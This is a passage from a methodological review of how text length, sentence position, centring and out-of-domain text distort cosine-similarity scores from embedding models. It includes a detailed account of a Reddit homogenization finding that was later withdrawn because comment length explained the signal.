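Their second experiment is less open to this objection. They reconstructed each text's vector as a weighted sum of its sentences' vectors and used the weights to measure each sentence's importance. The weighted sums explained 88% of the variation on average. Earlier sentences had higher weights. They then shuffled the sentences and repeated the analysis, in case this was only because writers put important things first. Whichever sentence came first still tended to get a higher weight.

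After shuffling, the correlation between a sentence's position and its weight was between −0.08 and −0.13, depending on how the models represent position. The bias is systematic but small, since position explains less than 2% of the variation in the weights.

Lee and colleagues suspect that truncation during training is the cause, but they didn't test this by training a model without truncation. Developers also cut off the ends of long training texts, so models are trained more on early positions than late ones.

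In a novelty score for abstracts, position bias gives extra weight to the background sentences at the start. A researcher can measure the effect by moving each abstract's last sentence to the front and scoring the abstract again. Since the content is the same, a large change would mean that the score depends on sentence order. Splitting a text into chunks can add to the problem, because each chunk has its own beginning.

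### The claim that attention blurs long texts

Long texts may also get less distinctive vectors even when the model reads the whole text. In *Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in PLM-based Models* (PLM stands for pretrained language model), Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025) report that the vectors of longer texts lie closer together, which they call length collapse. They attribute this to attention, the operation by which each layer mixes the token vectors.

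The weights in each mixture add up to 1, so a longer text leaves less for each token. Suppose every token gives its own vector 20 times the weight it gives any other token's. In a text of $n$ tokens, a token's own vector then makes up this share of the mixture:

$$\frac{20}{20 + (n-1)}$$

The token's own share of its output is 69% in a 10-token text, 17% in a 100-token text and 4% in a 500-token text. The rest is an average of the other tokens, which is almost the same for every token in a long text. After one layer, all the tokens in a long text are therefore close to the text's average.

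Zhou, Dai and colleagues prove that attention works like a low-pass filter, which removes rapid variation and keeps the steady part, and that longer inputs strengthen this effect. Over many layers, the token vectors lose what distinguishes them and keep only what they share. Real models slow this loss by adding each layer's input back to its output.

Their remedy, TempScale, divides the attention scores by a number called a temperature before the model turns them into weights, and it needs no further training. In the example, halving the temperature would raise the ratio from 20 to 400, and a token in a 100-token text would keep 80% of its own vector instead of 17%.

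Tokens within a text can become alike without different texts becoming alike. In the example, each token gives all the others equal weight, so smoothing does not change the average of the text's token vectors. Pooling by averaging would therefore give the same vector with or without smoothing, and two texts on different subjects would stay as far apart as before. Real attention is less even and can move the average, but texts become more alike only if it moves their averages in a shared direction.

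### The claim that changes of subject are responsible

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pooling and Semantic Shift* that pooling makes the embeddings of long texts more similar to one another, and that the effect is strongest when a text moves between subjects. They call this movement semantic shift.

A simple calculation shows how pooling could do this. Take two texts with $m$ sentences each, and give every sentence a vector of length 1. Let $w$ be the average cosine between different sentences within a text, and $b$ the average cosine between a sentence from one text and a sentence from the other. The cosine between the two texts' average vectors is then

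$$\frac{m\,b}{1+(m-1)\,w}$$

The table gives this cosine when $b$ is 0.5:

| Kind of text | $w$ | 1 sentence | 2 sentences | 10 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence repeated | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Stays fairly close to one subject | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Sentences picked at random | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

Averaging cancels out the differences between a text's sentences and keeps what sentences across the whole collection have in common. A random mixture of sentences therefore loses nearly everything that distinguished it from other random mixtures, while a text that repeats itself has no differences to cancel.

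Gao and colleagues' first theorem gives the average cosine distance between a text's sentences and the average of their vectors. For ten sentences, this distance is 0.05 if the sentences are 0.1 apart from one another, and 0.26 if they are 0.5 apart. They also tested five real encoders, which read a whole text at once instead of averaging separate sentences, on five collections of text. The rank correlation between the sentences' spread and their distance from the text's vector was between 0.82 and 0.99.

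Their main experiment uses sentences from scientific abstracts and from the novel *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. They join each sentence to copies of itself, to the sentences that follow it, or to sentences picked at random from the same collection, making texts of 2, 5 or 10 sentences. They then measure the average cosine distance between all the texts of one kind.

The distances shrank in every case as the texts got longer. On the abstracts, ten random sentences reduced the average distance about three times as much as ten copies of one sentence, and consecutive sentences had an effect between the two.

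Gao and colleagues also tested whether the lengthening changed which texts are closest to a given sentence. With ten copies, the closest text was almost always still the one built from that sentence. With one encoder, bge-large, this was true only 42% of the time for ten consecutive sentences from the abstracts and 57% of the time for ten random sentences. Gao and colleagues describe random mixing as the most damaging, but on this test bge-large did worse with consecutive sentences, possibly because successive texts in that condition share nine of their ten sentences and are hard to tell apart.

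The experiment shows that content matters a great deal, but it doesn't rule out an effect of length. Repeating a sentence still shrank the distances by about a third as much as using random sentences did. Repetition doesn't change the subject, and averaging identical sentence vectors should change nothing, so something else inside the model must cause this shrinkage. Attention is a candidate.

Their measure of semantic shift also depends on length. It multiplies the average distance between a text's sentences by the sum of the distances between neighbouring sentences, and that sum grows with every sentence added. If all the distances in a text are 0.4, its shift is 0.64 for five sentences and 1.44 for ten, although the longer text is no less coherent. A strong relationship between shift and crowding therefore partly reflects the effect of length.

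### A test that could settle the dispute

A researcher could test the two explanations by computing each text's vector in two ways, first by encoding the whole text at once, then by encoding each sentence alone and averaging the results, which prevents attention between sentences. If the vectors crowd together equally fast either way as texts get longer, pooling is enough to explain the crowding, as Gao and colleagues claim. If the whole-text vectors crowd together faster, and TempScale removes the difference, attention contributes as Zhou, Dai and colleagues claim.

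The texts would have to include some that stay on one subject for 50, 200 and 500 tokens without repetition. If the embeddings of these texts grew closer together as quickly with length as those of mixed texts, that would be strong evidence that length is the cause.

A distance-based novelty score would fall with length under either explanation, so the dispute matters less for measurement than for the remedy. Real texts get longer by adding new sentences, not copies, so they usually gain some variation as they grow. In the table, even the texts that stay close to one subject go from a cosine of 0.50 to 0.68. The fix is to change the model if attention is responsible, but if pooling is responsible, it makes more sense to split texts where the subject changes, which Gao and colleagues propose and report to work well for search.

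### Lengthening a text without adding content

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) had already studied length by copying text in *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics*. They trained a small model, MiniLM, on pairs of Quora questions, which averaged 14 tokens and were shorter than 30 tokens in 98.5% of cases. They then copied sentences 100 times and compared the cosines before and after.

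The cosine between "what is NLP?" (natural language processing) and "what is computer vision?" rose from 0.06 to 0.42. The cosine between two questions with nearly the same meaning rose from 0.50 to 0.63. Cosines also rose overall in a standard collection of sentence pairs, including for pairs with different meanings.

Before the training on questions, MiniLM showed the opposite pattern, and its cosines generally fell after copying. Its vectors were crowded together for ordinary sentences and more spread out for the copied ones. After the training, the vectors were well spread for short texts but crowded for long ones. Xiao and colleagues conclude that contrastive training spreads vectors out only at the lengths it covers.

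Their explanation involves the opening marker, which the copying doesn't repeat. Suppose a token gives 40% of its attention to the marker, 40% to the sentence's most important word and 20% to the other words. With 100 copies of the sentence, the marker's share drops below 1%, the important word's rises to 66% and the other words' rises to 33%. The important word gains the most, so all the vectors in the text move towards it. The explanation assumes that position has little effect on the vectors.

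Lengthening a text by copying it separates the effect of length from that of content, but models are rarely given such repetitive text. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) measured a related loss of information in Gemma 7B, a text-generating model. Two inputs made of different numbers of repeated digits became nearly indistinguishable at a length of around 50. With varied digits, the same trend appeared at greater lengths. Tests based on copies may therefore exaggerate the effect of length on ordinary prose.

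Training can also teach a model to treat similar length as a sign of similar meaning. SimCSE trains an encoder by feeding it each sentence twice with random parts of the network switched off. Because both inputs always have the same length, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *ESimCSE*, suspected that the model learns to expect similar meanings from texts of similar length. On seven datasets, SimCSE's scores differed from human ratings by an average of 18.2 points when the sentences' lengths differed by three or less, and by 16.3 points otherwise. The gap fits their explanation, but it is small, and the comparison doesn't show whether the model rated the similar-length pairs too high or too low.

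### A study that found no important length effect

Foland (2025), in *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization*, reached a more reassuring result with all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The study proposes a score for summaries that rewards keeping the meaning while cutting the length:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\ln(\text{tokens in summary} / \text{tokens in text})}{\ln(\text{cosine between summary and text})}$$

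A summary half as long as the text, with a cosine of 0.86 to it, scores about 4.6. The score would be unfair to short summaries if the cosine depended on length for reasons unrelated to meaning, so Foland checked whether it did.

Foland tested the effect of length on 490 generated paragraphs of 40 to 100 words, each with eight paraphrases, some concise and some wordy. The cosine between a paragraph and its paraphrases was typically above 0.9. It stayed flat when the lengths were similar and fell when they were very different. The fall could be an effect of length or a real loss of meaning. Foland then correlated each number in the vectors with the paraphrase's length relative to the original. The correlations centred on 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.2, and none exceeded 0.45. Foland concluded that length alone was unlikely to shift the cosine much.

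Those correlations are larger than chance would produce. Even if only the 490 original paragraphs count as independent observations, chance correlations would have a standard deviation of about 0.045. Length information therefore seems to be present weakly in many of the embedding's numbers. It may still have little effect on the cosine, and the paraphrase results suggest that this is the case when the texts have similar lengths.

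Foland also checked whether the summary score changed with text length, typically 200 to 500 words, and found at most a 10% change per 500 tokens. This result is harder to trust because the study gives the model's limit as 512 tokens, but the default cut is at 256. If Foland used the default, the model compared many summaries with only the first part of the text, while the formula counted the whole text.

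### Why the findings differ

The studies compared different kinds of text pairs. Foland mostly compared a text with a paraphrase or summary of itself. These pairs already have cosines near 1, so an effect that raises the cosine between unrelated texts would hardly show in them. Xiao and colleagues saw the largest change in a pair of unrelated questions.

The two studies also tested different text lengths relative to their models' training data. Foland's short paragraphs were probably within or close to the 128 tokens on which all-MiniLM-L6-v2 was trained. Xiao and colleagues made questions 100 times longer than those their model was trained on, far outside the range where its vectors are spread out.

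The same difference in length could also distort one encoder's scores badly and barely affect another's, because length multiplies $b$, the cosine between unrelated sentences, in the pooling formula. For Foland's encoder, the cosines between unrelated paragraphs centred near 0, so length could raise scores only a little. For the encoder bge-large, Gao and colleagues found an average cosine of about 0.5 between sentences from scientific abstracts, so length could raise scores much more.

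### Long-context encoders

Newer encoders accept far longer texts. Qwen3-Embedding, which Alibaba released in 2025, takes up to about 32,000 tokens, so researchers can embed most full research papers without truncating them or choosing a rule for combining chunks.

A model's maximum input length is a poor guide to the other two limits. As Aarsen's test illustrates, a model may accept texts longer than those it was trained on, and developers don't always report how many long texts they used in training. A novelty score validated only on abstracts has not been validated for full papers, even if the encoder can process them without difficulty.

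Position bias also persists in encoders that accept longer inputs. Lee and colleagues included three that accept about 8,000 tokens (BGE-m3, Nomic-Embed-Text-v1.5 and Jina-Embeddings-v2) and found the bias in every group of models, although it was weakest in the group with Jina's encoder.

A longer input can also make the blurring worse, because one vector has to represent more subjects. In the pooling formula, most of the increase in cosine comes within the first ten sentences if the text stays equally coherent. With $w$ at 0.7 and $b$ at 0.5, the cosine is 0.68 at ten sentences and never exceeds 0.71. But a full paper moves from earlier literature to methods, results and limitations, so its sentences are less alike than those of its abstract. If $w$ drops to 0.55 and $b$ stays at 0.5, the cosine between two long papers approaches 0.91. Two papers with different findings could then look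 almost the same, and a researcher might measure novelty better by encoding only the paragraphs that state the findings.

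## Length differences that look like differences in meaning

Length causes the most error when a researcher compares groups or periods, because the texts on each side often differ in average length. The best-documented case is a study of political discussion on Reddit, *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization and Shared Language Technology*, in which Liu (2026) tested whether comments had become more alike since ChatGPT launched at the end of November 2022. Liu used 6.06 million comments from 2019 to 2025 on two forums, r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal, where users label their own politics.

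Liu calculated the average cosine between all pairs of comments from each political group in each month. The vectors came from DeBERTa, a Microsoft model related to BERT and not trained on sentence similarity. Conservatives' comments had been growing less alike until late 2022, when their average cosine departed from that trend by 0.0081. Liberals showed no comparable change. The result held under several statistical designs, and Liu concluded that conservative discourse had lost diversity.

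A few months later, Liu and Mingyu Shu published a reanalysis, *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, which found that the score had mostly tracked comment length. Conservatives' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped shrinking. Liu has withdrawn the original claim.

### What an average cosine measures

Let $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ be the vectors of a month's comments, each scaled to length 1, and let $s$ be their sum. The product $s \cdot s$ contains the cosine of every comment with every other comment, and of every comment with itself. The $n$ self-comparisons each equal 1, so removing them and dividing by the number of remaining terms gives the average cosine, $H$:

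$$H = \frac{\|s\|^2 - n}{n(n-1)}$$

For a month with 3,000 comments, this identity replaces a separate calculation for each of about 4.5 million pairs with a single sum. *Multiplex coupling* (2026) uses the same result to measure how close the documents in a cluster are.

The identity also shows what the score responds to. If $m = s/n$ is the average vector, then

$$H = \frac{n\|m\|^2 - 1}{n-1} \approx \|m\|^2$$

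The average cosine is nearly the squared length of the group's average vector. For 3,000 comments with $\|m\|^2 = 0.93$, the two differ by about 0.00002.

Averaging, like pooling, cancels most of what differs between the vectors and keeps what they share. When the vectors' average component along the shared direction rises from 0.95 to 0.98, $H$ rises from about 0.90 to about 0.96, even if people's opinions are just as varied.

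Liu and Shu found that the direction contributing most to $H$ accounted for 99.9% of it in DeBERTa, and for 99.4% and 94.4% in two sentence encoders, BGE and mpnet. In DeBERTa and BGE, this direction's contribution tended to increase with average comment length (correlations of 0.78 and 0.88, with length on a logarithmic scale). In mpnet, most of the length signal was in directions that contribute little to $H$.

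In *The Semantic Bottleneck*, Landau, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) found a similar link to length while choosing an embedding model for reconstructing heard sentences from brain recordings. The rank correlation between sentence length and the models' leading directions was 0.82 for SONAR, 0.57 for T5 and 0.43 for ADA.

### The cosine of two random texts

Ethayarajh calculated the average cosine of random pairs of words, and the same average for random pairs of whole texts also gives a baseline. The table shows some results from *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, which used sentences from seven standard datasets.

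| Model | Trained to compare texts? | Average cosine of random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | 0.996 |
| RoBERTa | No | 0.954 |
| E5-large | Yes | 0.696 |
| BERT (smaller version) | No | 0.549 |
| BGE-base | Yes | 0.316 |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | Yes | 0.018 |
| all-mpnet-base | Yes | 0.016 |

The problem isn't limited to English. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) reports averages from 0.78 to 0.98 for four Turkish models of the BERT type.

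Training a model to compare texts usually lowers the baseline, but E5-large is an exception. The baseline also depends on the texts, so researchers have to measure it on their own collection. Random pairs of Reddit comments had an average cosine of 0.520 with BGE and 0.111 with mpnet, both well above the values in the table. With DeBERTa the average was 0.924.

The same cosine can indicate very different degrees of similarity in different models. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compares six encoders on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, with the ratings rescaled to 0–1. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average rating of 0.76 with one encoder and 0.19 with another. Tacheny fits an increasing function for each encoder to convert its cosines to the human scale. This makes encoders comparable, but the function's only input is the cosine, so two long texts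 that have a high cosine because they are long will also get a high converted score.

A high baseline doesn't necessarily prevent a model from ranking text pairs well. For E5-large, cosine ranks pairs about as well as any simple alternative, because no single dimension holds much of the variation among its vectors. A high baseline is a bigger problem for a study of trends. Liu's whole effect was a shift of 0.0081 in a score that started at about 0.93, so even a weak influence of length could exceed it.

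### The same comments at different lengths

To measure that influence, Liu and Shu took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words and cut each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. The average cosine under DeBERTa rose steadily, from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. That increase is eight times as large as the reported break in conservative discourse.

BGE's average rose even more, from 0.452 to 0.612, so using a sentence encoder doesn't necessarily prevent the length effect. Only mpnet's average stayed nearly flat, between 0.125 and 0.151.

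Liu and Shu describe the content as fixed, but cutting a comment to ten words removes most of what it says, so only the writers and their subjects stay the same. Naturally short and long comments show the same pattern. Random pairs of comments under 15 words had an average DeBERTa cosine of 0.879, compared with 0.970 for pairs of comments over 120 words. The two suggested reasons why the vectors of long texts converge are pooling and attention.

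The truncation test shows that length can move the score but not that it did so on Reddit.

### A placebo that keeps only the lengths

Liu and Shu then replaced every comment in a sample of 915,225 with a random comment from the same length band, drawn from any group and any month. The longest comment in each band was about 1.4 times as long as the shortest. The substitute data keep each month's mix of lengths but lose any connection to the month, the forum or the writer's politics. Liu and Shu call this a length-only placebo and repeated it fifty times.

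The placebo series for conservatives correlated with the real one at 0.97, with the same steep fall in 2019 and 2020, low point in 2022 and flat stretch afterwards. Liu's main comparison was the jump among conservatives minus the jump among liberals. In this sample, that difference was 0.0089 with the real comments and averaged 0.0072 with the placebo, so length alone reproduced 81% of it.

An interrupted time series analysis fits a line to the months before an event and tests whether later months depart from it. As conservatives' comments got shorter, their average cosine fell, which looked like growing diversity. The fitted line therefore predicted a further fall after 2022. But the comments had stopped shrinking, so the cosine levelled off above the line, and the analysis showed a false break towards uniformity.

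Short comments may differ from long ones in what they say, so the placebo's matching on length could carry over some content. A simulation by Liu and Shu avoids this problem by drawing every month's comments from one pool of 8,000 long comments and cutting them to the lengths people actually wrote that month. Because the pool never changed, only the lengths could differ between months. The simulation reproduced 78% of the DeBERTa result and 96% of the BGE result.

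These percentages are less precise than they look, because the 0.0089 is a noisy estimate. In a second simulation, one group's median comment length fell by 30% over the first two years, the other group's stayed constant, and nothing happened in December 2022. The analysis still falsely found a statistically significant break at that date in 55% of runs with DeBERTa, 70% with BGE and 10% with mpnet. Even with no change in length, it found a significant break in 10–15% of runs instead of the expected 5%.

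In the original paper, Liu repeated the analysis with 2,377 possible dates, and about half of them gave a larger shift than the ChatGPT date. This was a warning, but Liu read it as a sign that the change had built up gradually. Liu now says that this test should have been the main one. Several statistical designs agreed with each other, but that was no safeguard because they all used the same monthly cosines.

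### Comparing comments of similar length

Liu and Shu prefer to correct for length by comparing comments of similar length. They sort comments into five length bands (with cuts at 15, 28, 47 and 86 words), calculate the average cosine within each band, and give the five averages equal weight. These weights stay the same even if comments get shorter and more of them fall into the lower bands.

The table shows the difference between the two camps' jumps under three treatments, in standard deviations of each monthly series in 2021–22.

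| Treatment | DeBERTa | BGE | mpnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.96 | 2.63 | 0.67 |
| Subtract the mean vector, then rescale to length 1 | 8.87 | 3.28 | 1.59 |
| Compare within length bands | 1.09 | 0.44 | 0.08 |

After sorting by length, none of the differences is statistically distinguishable from zero. With mpnet vectors for all 6.06 million comments, the difference was 0.00.

Sorting by length doesn't completely remove the influence of length, because lengths still vary within each band, especially the top one. In a separate check on conservatives' comments, Liu found that the correlation between the real series and its length placebo fell from 0.97 to 0.36 with DeBERTa, 0.41 with BGE and 0.17 with mpnet. Sorting is also appropriate only if length is a nuisance variable. If AI tools lead people to write longer comments that cover the same standard points, the extra length is part of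 the effect the researcher wanted to detect, and sorting would hide some of it.

Liu estimates that the corrected data had an 80% chance of revealing a jump among conservatives about half as large as the one originally reported, so a jump of the reported size is unlikely. But the comparison between the two camps could reliably detect only differences of about 3.5 standard deviations or more, so a modest difference could still exist.

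The result also depends on when the baseline starts. If it starts in 2021 instead of 2019, the corrected mpnet data show a jump among conservatives and a larger one among left-wing users of the same forum. Only the larger jump remains statistically significant after adjusting for the number of tests.

The corrected measure can still detect change. On r/AskConservatives, the squared distance between the average left-wing comment and the average right-wing comment fell from 0.0145 in 2019 to 0.0018 in 2022. A length placebo gave values below 0.001 throughout, so length doesn't explain the fall. The two camps' comments had therefore become more alike before ChatGPT existed, and Liu and Shu don't know why.

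Like length, news is a nuisance variable in these data. The similarity of comments in different discussion threads rose sharply in weeks with major political news, because people were discussing the same events, and the rise was gone by the sixth week. The largest jump on r/AskALiberal came in the week of 7 October 2023. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute some of the rise caused by news to AI.

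The reanalysis shows that the original score lacked discriminant validity, but the corrected score's convergent validity is untested because nobody has compared that score with human judgements of how varied the comments are. Liu and Shu also chose their correction after seeing the problem. A null result on two political forums doesn't show that AI has left public writing unchanged elsewhere.

### Stack Exchange, where answers got longer

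Liu and Shu repeated the tests on 575,000 answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The answers date from January 2018 to March 2024 and come from four technical sites and four on subjects such as history and travel.

On two of the technical sites, Super User and Unix & Linux, DeBERTa's average cosine jumped by about 1.6 standard deviations after ChatGPT's launch. The length placebo jumped by 1.9 and 2.1 standard deviations, and once Liu and Shu removed what it predicted, the remaining shifts were −0.32 and −0.05. Without the placebo, a researcher could easily have reported the jump in cosine as AI making technical writing more uniform.

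The lengths had moved in the opposite direction from Reddit's, with average answers growing from 103 to 109 words on Super User and from 95 to 110 on Unix & Linux. This growth produced the false signal, whereas the one on Reddit appeared because comments stopped shrinking. So a researcher can't assume that only longer texts cause false signals.

Encoders' sensitivity to length also differed between the two sites. BGE was highly sensitive to length on Reddit but barely sensitive to it on Stack Exchange. With mpnet, similarity fell as answers grew to about 40 words. A length test on one collection therefore doesn't establish how the same encoder will behave on another.

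### When centring reverses a real effect

Centring, the first step in Mu and Viswanath's correction for crowded vectors, subtracts the collection's mean vector. Researchers then often rescale each vector to length 1 (renormalisation). On Reddit this didn't remove the influence of length. After centring, the DeBERTa similarity of the truncated comments was 0.337 at 10 words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150. Very short and very long comments each occupy their own region away from the mean, so centring makes the comments within each group look alike.

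Removing the leading direction altogether didn't work reliably either. The estimated difference between the camps swung from 15.1 standard deviations to −2.3 depending on the starting date. The technique can help with a different task, making cosine agree more closely with human labels. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, removing the ten leading directions raised that agreement from 0.324 to 0.417 for nine crowded models, but lowered it by 0.014 for ten well-spread models, because their leading directions carried meaning.

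Centring can also distort a genuine finding, as Liu and Shu found when they reanalysed the experiment in Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024). Doshi and Hauser randomly assigned 293 people to write an eight-sentence story with no AI help, with the option of one story idea from GPT-4, or with the option of up to five. They compared each story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group. On a scale from 0 to 100, stories by people who could ask for one idea were 0.87 points more similar to the rest of their group than stories written without AI. The scores of stories written without AI covered a range of 8.1 points.

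Liu and Shu found the effect again when they encoded the stories with DeBERTa, BGE and mpnet and left the vectors uncentred. On Doshi and Hauser's measure, it was 0.29 to 0.50 standard deviations. When they centred and renormalised the vectors, the effect changed sign with all three encoders, and the stories written with AI help looked less alike, by 0.23 to 0.39 standard deviations.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are two stories in each of the three groups, and each story is a vector of three numbers:

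| | Both AI groups | No AI |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors of the two stories | (−0.25, 0.25, 1) and (−0.25, −0.25, 1) | (0.5, 0.3, 1) and (0.5, −0.3, 1) |
| Cosine before centring | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Straight-line distance | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Cosine after centring | 0.00 | 0.47 |

Before centring, the AI stories are more alike on both measures. The average of all six vectors, (0, 0, 1), lies nearer to the AI stories because they make up two thirds of the collection. Subtracting it leaves the AI stories with short vectors that point in different directions. Cosine ignores length, so these small differences count as much as large ones. The stories written without AI lie further from the average and on the same side of it, so they look similar after centring.

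The same thing happened in the real data, where the AI-assisted stories lay closer to the overall average and their centred vectors were shorter. So centring and then renormalising is risky whenever one group's texts are more typical of the collection than another's.

The safer choice is a measure that centring can't affect. For vectors of length 1,

$$\cos(x,y) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\|x-y\|^2$$

Subtracting the same vector from $x$ and $y$ leaves the distance between them unchanged. The problem arises only if the researcher then rescales the vectors. When Liu and Shu measured each story's squared distance from the average of the other stories in its group, they recovered the original effect with every encoder, at 0.29 to 0.52 standard deviations. This measure still needs a correction for length, because distances between vectors can shrink as texts get longer.

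### What random assignment protects against

Doshi and Hauser's result held even with DeBERTa, the encoder that produced the false finding on Reddit. Liu and Shu conclude that a strong experimental design protects against errors from a weak encoder.

Random assignment makes the groups of writers comparable, and everyone wrote on the same three topics during the same study. So if the groups' scores differ by more than chance would explain, the AI ideas caused the difference. But they could have done so by changing the stories' length rather than their content.

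The AI-assisted stories were 10–17% longer, although every story had exactly eight sentences. When Liu and Shu controlled for length, the DeBERTa effect was 0.21 standard deviations (p = 0.06). The eight-sentence rule probably helped keep the lengths close. If an experiment let people write as much as they liked, length could differ much more between groups, and random assignment would not correct the difference.

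A researcher running such an experiment can set a word limit, check whether the groups' lengths differ anyway, and compare stories within length bands. The researcher can also use the length placebo, drawing random stories of matching length from all the groups. If these stories reproduce the difference, length explains it.

### Exposure in other studies

Liu and Shu looked for other studies that use embedding similarity to measure whether texts are becoming more uniform. They found 31 and rated each one's exposure to the length problem from its choice of encoder, its treatment of length and whether it compared periods. Counting a rating of medium or higher as at risk, the results were:

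| Type of encoder | Comparisons between groups: at risk | Comparisons over time: at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Language models not trained for similarity | 3 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
| Commercial embedding services | 0 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
| Sentence encoders | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |
| Other or unclear | 1 of 1 | 0 of 2 |

Ten of the 31 studies are therefore at risk, and six of those ten compare time periods. As far as Liu and Shu could verify, none of the 12 studies over time adjusted its similarity scores for length.

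The ratings describe conditions for an error, not observed errors. They are Liu and Shu's own judgements, four of them rest on incomplete information, and the search didn't cover the whole literature.

Of the 12 studies, only *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) centred its vectors. It compared 61,565 programs submitted to competitions on Kaggle, a data-science site. After ChatGPT's release, programs in the same competition became more alike in their literal code but not in their approach, which the study measured with an embedding model for code.

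Burtch centred and renormalised the vectors and calls this standard practice. The story experiment shows that these steps can hide a real convergence, so the null result for approach needs a check that avoids them. Burtch's second measure, the number of independent directions a competition's programs spread across, is a partial check because it doesn't use renormalisation. It didn't change significantly for the embeddings either. Neither measure adjusts for program length.

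The length placebo would be an easy next step for Burtch and the ten studies at risk, because it needs only the length of each text and the vectors already computed.

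## Out-of-domain text, and general versus specialist models

Matching texts for length doesn't help if the model handles one kind of text badly. Text is out of domain when that kind of text is rare or absent in the model's training data.

### What makes up a domain

Language researchers use the word "domain" loosely. According to *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP* (2016), it can refer to topic, genre, style, medium, language or even the writers' social background, and there is no generally agreed definition. *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), a survey, defines a domain by the text's source, topic and genre.

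Listing the parts separately helps with measurement, because a researcher who applies a score to new texts may change only one part. Each example here differs from the same starting point, a current English Wikipedia article about depression.

| Part | What it covers | A text that differs mainly in this part |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The subject | A Wikipedia article about tax law |
| Genre | The purpose and form | A short story about a depressed man |
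| Register | The level of formality | A chatty blog post explaining depression |
| Period | When someone wrote it | An encyclopaedia entry on melancholia from 1890 |
| Language | The language | The Dutch Wikipedia article about depression |

Even people find some of these parts hard to recognise. In *Can Humans Identify Domains?*, Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024) asked 12 annotators to label the genre and topic of about 9,100 English sentences, with three people labelling each. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement on genre was 0.53 for single sentences and 0.66 for passages of five. Agreement on topic, chosen from a list of 100, was 0.42 for single sentences and 0.38 for passages. Reporting that two collections "come from the same domain" therefore gives readers very little information, and it is more useful to say which of the five parts they share.

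A text can be out of domain for a model without any vocabulary mismatch. "The tenant shall pay the rent on the first day of each month" contains only common words, and BERT's tokeniser should keep them whole. But BERT learned from books and Wikipedia, which probably contain few contracts, so a lease is likely to be out of domain for it. Conversely, a cell biology paper full of protein names is in domain for SciBERT, which was trained mostly on such papers, even though its tokeniser splits many of the names.

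The period a text comes from is the easiest part of its domain to overlook, because the words can look familiar. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2025) compares the titles of early modern scientific works and patents. It uses MacBERTh, a BERT model trained on historical English, to avoid the risk that a model trained on modern text would place "phlogiston" far from other scientific terms. Chemists of the time treated phlogiston, a substance they believed burning released, as an ordinary concept.

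The problem can appear in a collection that spans only a few decades. When *HistoRAG* (2026) searched texts from 1950 to 1979 by cosine similarity, the earliest years appeared too rarely in the results, a gap that was not visible in totals by decade.

### When the training data are undisclosed

The developers of BERT and SciBERT described their training text, so a researcher can reasonably guess what is out of domain for those models. Many newer models come without such a description. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, notes that the training data mixture is usually opaque, which makes it hard to say which kinds of text it covers.

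*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a small model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple GPT-4-generated stories that should contain no typos. The experimenters then add typos to a chosen share of the words, so they know exactly how unfamiliar each text is. Nobody can do this with a commercial embedding model. *OODBench* (2026), which concerns models that process both images and text, argues that the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar data becomes ill-defined once training covers much of the web.

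When a developer doesn't disclose a model's training data, researchers can only guess whether a text is out of domain, and the answer is probably a matter of degree. This is less damaging for measurement because the validated range doesn't depend on the training data. It depends on the texts the raters read, which researchers can find out.

### What a model does with unfamiliar text

An embedding model returns a vector for any text, however unfamiliar. In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026) show that the vector gives little warning that the text is unfamiliar. They copied each sentence in several collections, adding an article ("a" or "the") to some copies, which barely affects the meaning, and "not" to others, which usually reverses it. A good model should keep the copies with an extra article closer to the originals. Keuren and colleagues measured how far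 the two sets of cosine similarities to the originals overlapped, from 0 (completely separate) to 1 (identical).

For a BERT model trained on Dutch, the overlap was 0.02 on short Dutch descriptions of job skills, 0.09 on short Dutch sentences from web pages, and 0.81 on short English sentences from web pages. The model's cosines for the English sentences hardly distinguished a change of meaning from a stray article such as "the".

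Unfamiliar texts can also have vectors that are too close together. If a model doesn't capture the differences between leases, their vectors will mostly reflect what all leases share, such as format and legal phrasing. Every lease would then look similar to every other, and novelty scores would be low across the whole collection.

A narrow band of cosines doesn't prove that the texts are unfamiliar to the model. *HINDSIGHT* (Jiang, 2026) used SPECTER2 to compare 200 research ideas written by a language model with 27,589 later papers on artificial intelligence. The cosines ran from 0.91 to 0.98, although SPECTER2 was built for scientific papers.

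In a band that narrow, a small change in the cut-off for a match can change the results a great deal. Jiang counted an idea as matching a later paper if their cosine reached the cut-off. With the cut-off at 0.93 or below, nearly every idea matched something. At 0.96, 81% of the ideas matched when the language model had access to earlier papers, compared with 42% when it didn't. Jiang also scored each idea by the impact of the papers it matched. Ideas generated with access to earlier papers scored 1.1 times as high as the others at a cut-off of 0.93, and 3.8 times as high at 0.965.

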